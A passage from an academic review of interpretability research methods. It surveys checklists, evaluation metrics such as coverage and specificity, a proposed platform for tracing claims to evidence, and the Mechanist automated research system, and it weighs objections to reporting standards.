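3. number the assumptions and give the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, or describe a result that would count against it;
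5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

For the names circuit in GPT-2, the numbered assumptions would be that (1) the circuit contains every pathway for the task, (2) patching does not activate other pathways, and (3) the logit difference captures the behaviour. Later work has challenged the first two. For example, Chen and colleagues showed that searching in only one direction can miss redundant pathways.

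Sarpong and Commey give a more detailed checklist for a narrower set of methods, those that divide a prediction among its input features. Three of its ten items define the question: the model and output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms satisfied, and the approximation error. The last three cover the evidence: a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that apply.

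Two short examples show that a full report need not be long. One uses integrated gradients to explain an image classifier's output relative to a blurred copy of the image, with 200 points along the path between the two images. It reports an approximation error of less than 1 per cent, compared with a run of 2,000 points, and lists saturation and unrealistic images along the path as known failures.

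Such a checklist can fix baseline dependence, for example. Sarpong and Commey argue that this dependence is a fault only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the scores as the only correct ones. The checklist does not cover mechanistic interpretability, but much of it would apply to attribution patching, where the contrasting prompt serves as the baseline.

### The five-part evaluation framework

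The review by Barez and colleagues proposes a common set of measurements for all mechanistic methods, in five groups:

- *Attribution faithfulness* is how well a method's scores match the measured effects of interventions.
- *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- *Stability* is whether a finding survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases.
- *Causal validity* is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
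- *Human interpretability* is whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

Researchers would report all five, including the cases where the method failed, along with baselines such as random directions. For a probe, the recommended tests include refitting it on different samples, intervening on its direction and searching the training data for confounds. The illustrative record above lacks several of these.

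The framework's scores are comparable only if researchers record how they calculated them. Coverage, one measure of completeness, is the share of prompts on which an intervention has an effect of at least τ. If the effects on four prompts are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, coverage is 75 per cent with τ = 0.05 and 50 per cent with τ = 0.2. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation changes refusal (the target) by 0.4 and each control by 0.1, specificity is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 with one control and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 with four. A researcher could therefore raise the score by testing fewer controls.

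Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that measuring all five groups could be too expensive for large studies. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

### Tracing claims to their evidence

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform that, unlike a checklist, could be updated after publication. Researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of individual plots or metrics, and link each claim to the assumptions and experiments behind it. If someone later showed an assumption to be false, the platform would lower the score of every claim that depended on it and alert the people following those claims.

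Early conclusions about BERT from amnesic probing depended on the assumption that INLP deletes little besides the chosen property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later found this assumption to be wrong. If each paper's dependence on it had been recorded, readers could have used this finding to identify every conclusion that relied on INLP, including those in papers the team had never read.

Lan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical audit of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The study passes checks on its data, corrupted prompts and baselines, and the auditors reproduce its main plots. But it measures success only by the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors use the logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have little or negative effect. Zhang and Nanda had already documented that the two metrics can disagree, so an auditor with a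 record of known failures would know to check this first.

The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues have built a small demonstration in which a language model reads a written account of a circuit and looks for evidence on points such as necessity, robustness and random seeds. In an example based on the names task, the model found no evidence that the researchers had tried several initialisations. The tool assesses only the written account, so it would not detect that a reported experiment had gone wrong.

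### A working library of methods

The closest thing to a working record of methods and their limits is part of an automated research system described in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The system's AI agents propose hypotheses about language models, run experiments and check the results. They have a library of 32 interpretability methods and a database of about 13,000 papers and blog posts. A language model recorded each document's methods, findings and limitations, leaving a field empty if the text was unclear. Three people checked 100 of these records and found that more than 90 per cent were accurate.

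The database links documents to methods, so an agent can look for limitations that other users of a method have reported. But it includes only limitations that authors stated explicitly. If the ten papers that Lin and Liu coded are typical, it will lack many of the most important assumptions.

The system also has an agent that repeats supported findings with other methods, datasets or models. Wang and colleagues tested the whole system on claims from 16 interpretability papers, without giving it access to the papers or their code. Human experts scored its experimental design at 83.3 per cent, and it scored about 9 to 13 per cent above Claude Code, a general coding agent, on each of four aspects of reliability. The test did not measure how much the recorded limitations contributed to these scores.

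| Proposal | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules (Lin and Liu) | Assumptions behind causal claims | Proposed to conferences |
| Claims checklist (Joshi and colleagues) | Whether a claim matches its method | Published as a form for authors |
| Attribution checklist (Sarpong and Commey) | Choices behind input attributions | Proposal with two specimens |
| Five-part framework (Barez and colleagues) | Scores for any mechanistic method | Proposal, though many of the metrics and several related benchmarks are in use |
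| Review platform (Lan and colleagues) | Claims, their evidence and later corrections | Proposal with a small demonstration |
| *Mechanist* (Wang and colleagues) | Methods, findings and stated limitations | Working system with public code |

The reporting scheme in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is also a proposal. It would have researchers declare their questions, the explanations they allow and their error measure. Barez and colleagues describe the platform idea as largely conceptual, and their judgement carries some weight because three of them helped to write the platform proposal.

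### Objections to standard records

A completed checklist could easily make a weak study look sound. Sarpong and Commey's other example explains a credit-risk model using 1,000 reference records from the training data and reports no sampling error, but choosing those records introduces some unless the training set had only 1,000. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be one consideration among several, and Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate. Both replies depend on a reviewer who understands the method. A checklist can't replace that reviewer, but it makes the questionable entry visible.

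Another objection is that interpretability is too young for standards, because they would discourage new methods or soon be out of date. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines can be minimal and open to revision, and that broad techniques such as patching last longer than particular tools. They cite a 2001 standard in biology that set out the minimum information researchers should report about microarray experiments.

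The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports the objection. An early standard might well have set a minimum for explained variance, but Korznikov and colleagues later showed that explained variance is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found the true features. This is a stronger argument against requiring minimum scores than against requiring disclosure, though. If researchers stop trusting a measure, they can still use a record of the measure, the baseline and the data to identify which old results to re-examine.

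The most serious objection is that practical success is enough: if a steering vector reliably changes a model's behaviour, its user may not care whether it matches a real concept. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "reliably" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success may be enough for exploration, but note that edits to a model's knowledge can revert when a question is paraphrased and that probes can fail on new kinds of data. Success on one test is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail in use.

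Recording a method's assumptions matters more when its user is unlikely to find out about failures. A company that runs a probe on its own traffic and regularly labels a sample of the results can measure the error rate directly, and may never need to know what the probe's direction represents. It would still need to record the models, inputs and failures, because a new model version could change the error rate before the next sample is labelled. For a rare behaviour such as sabotage, the company may have no labelled failures to learn from, and would then have to rely on the assumptions behind the probe.
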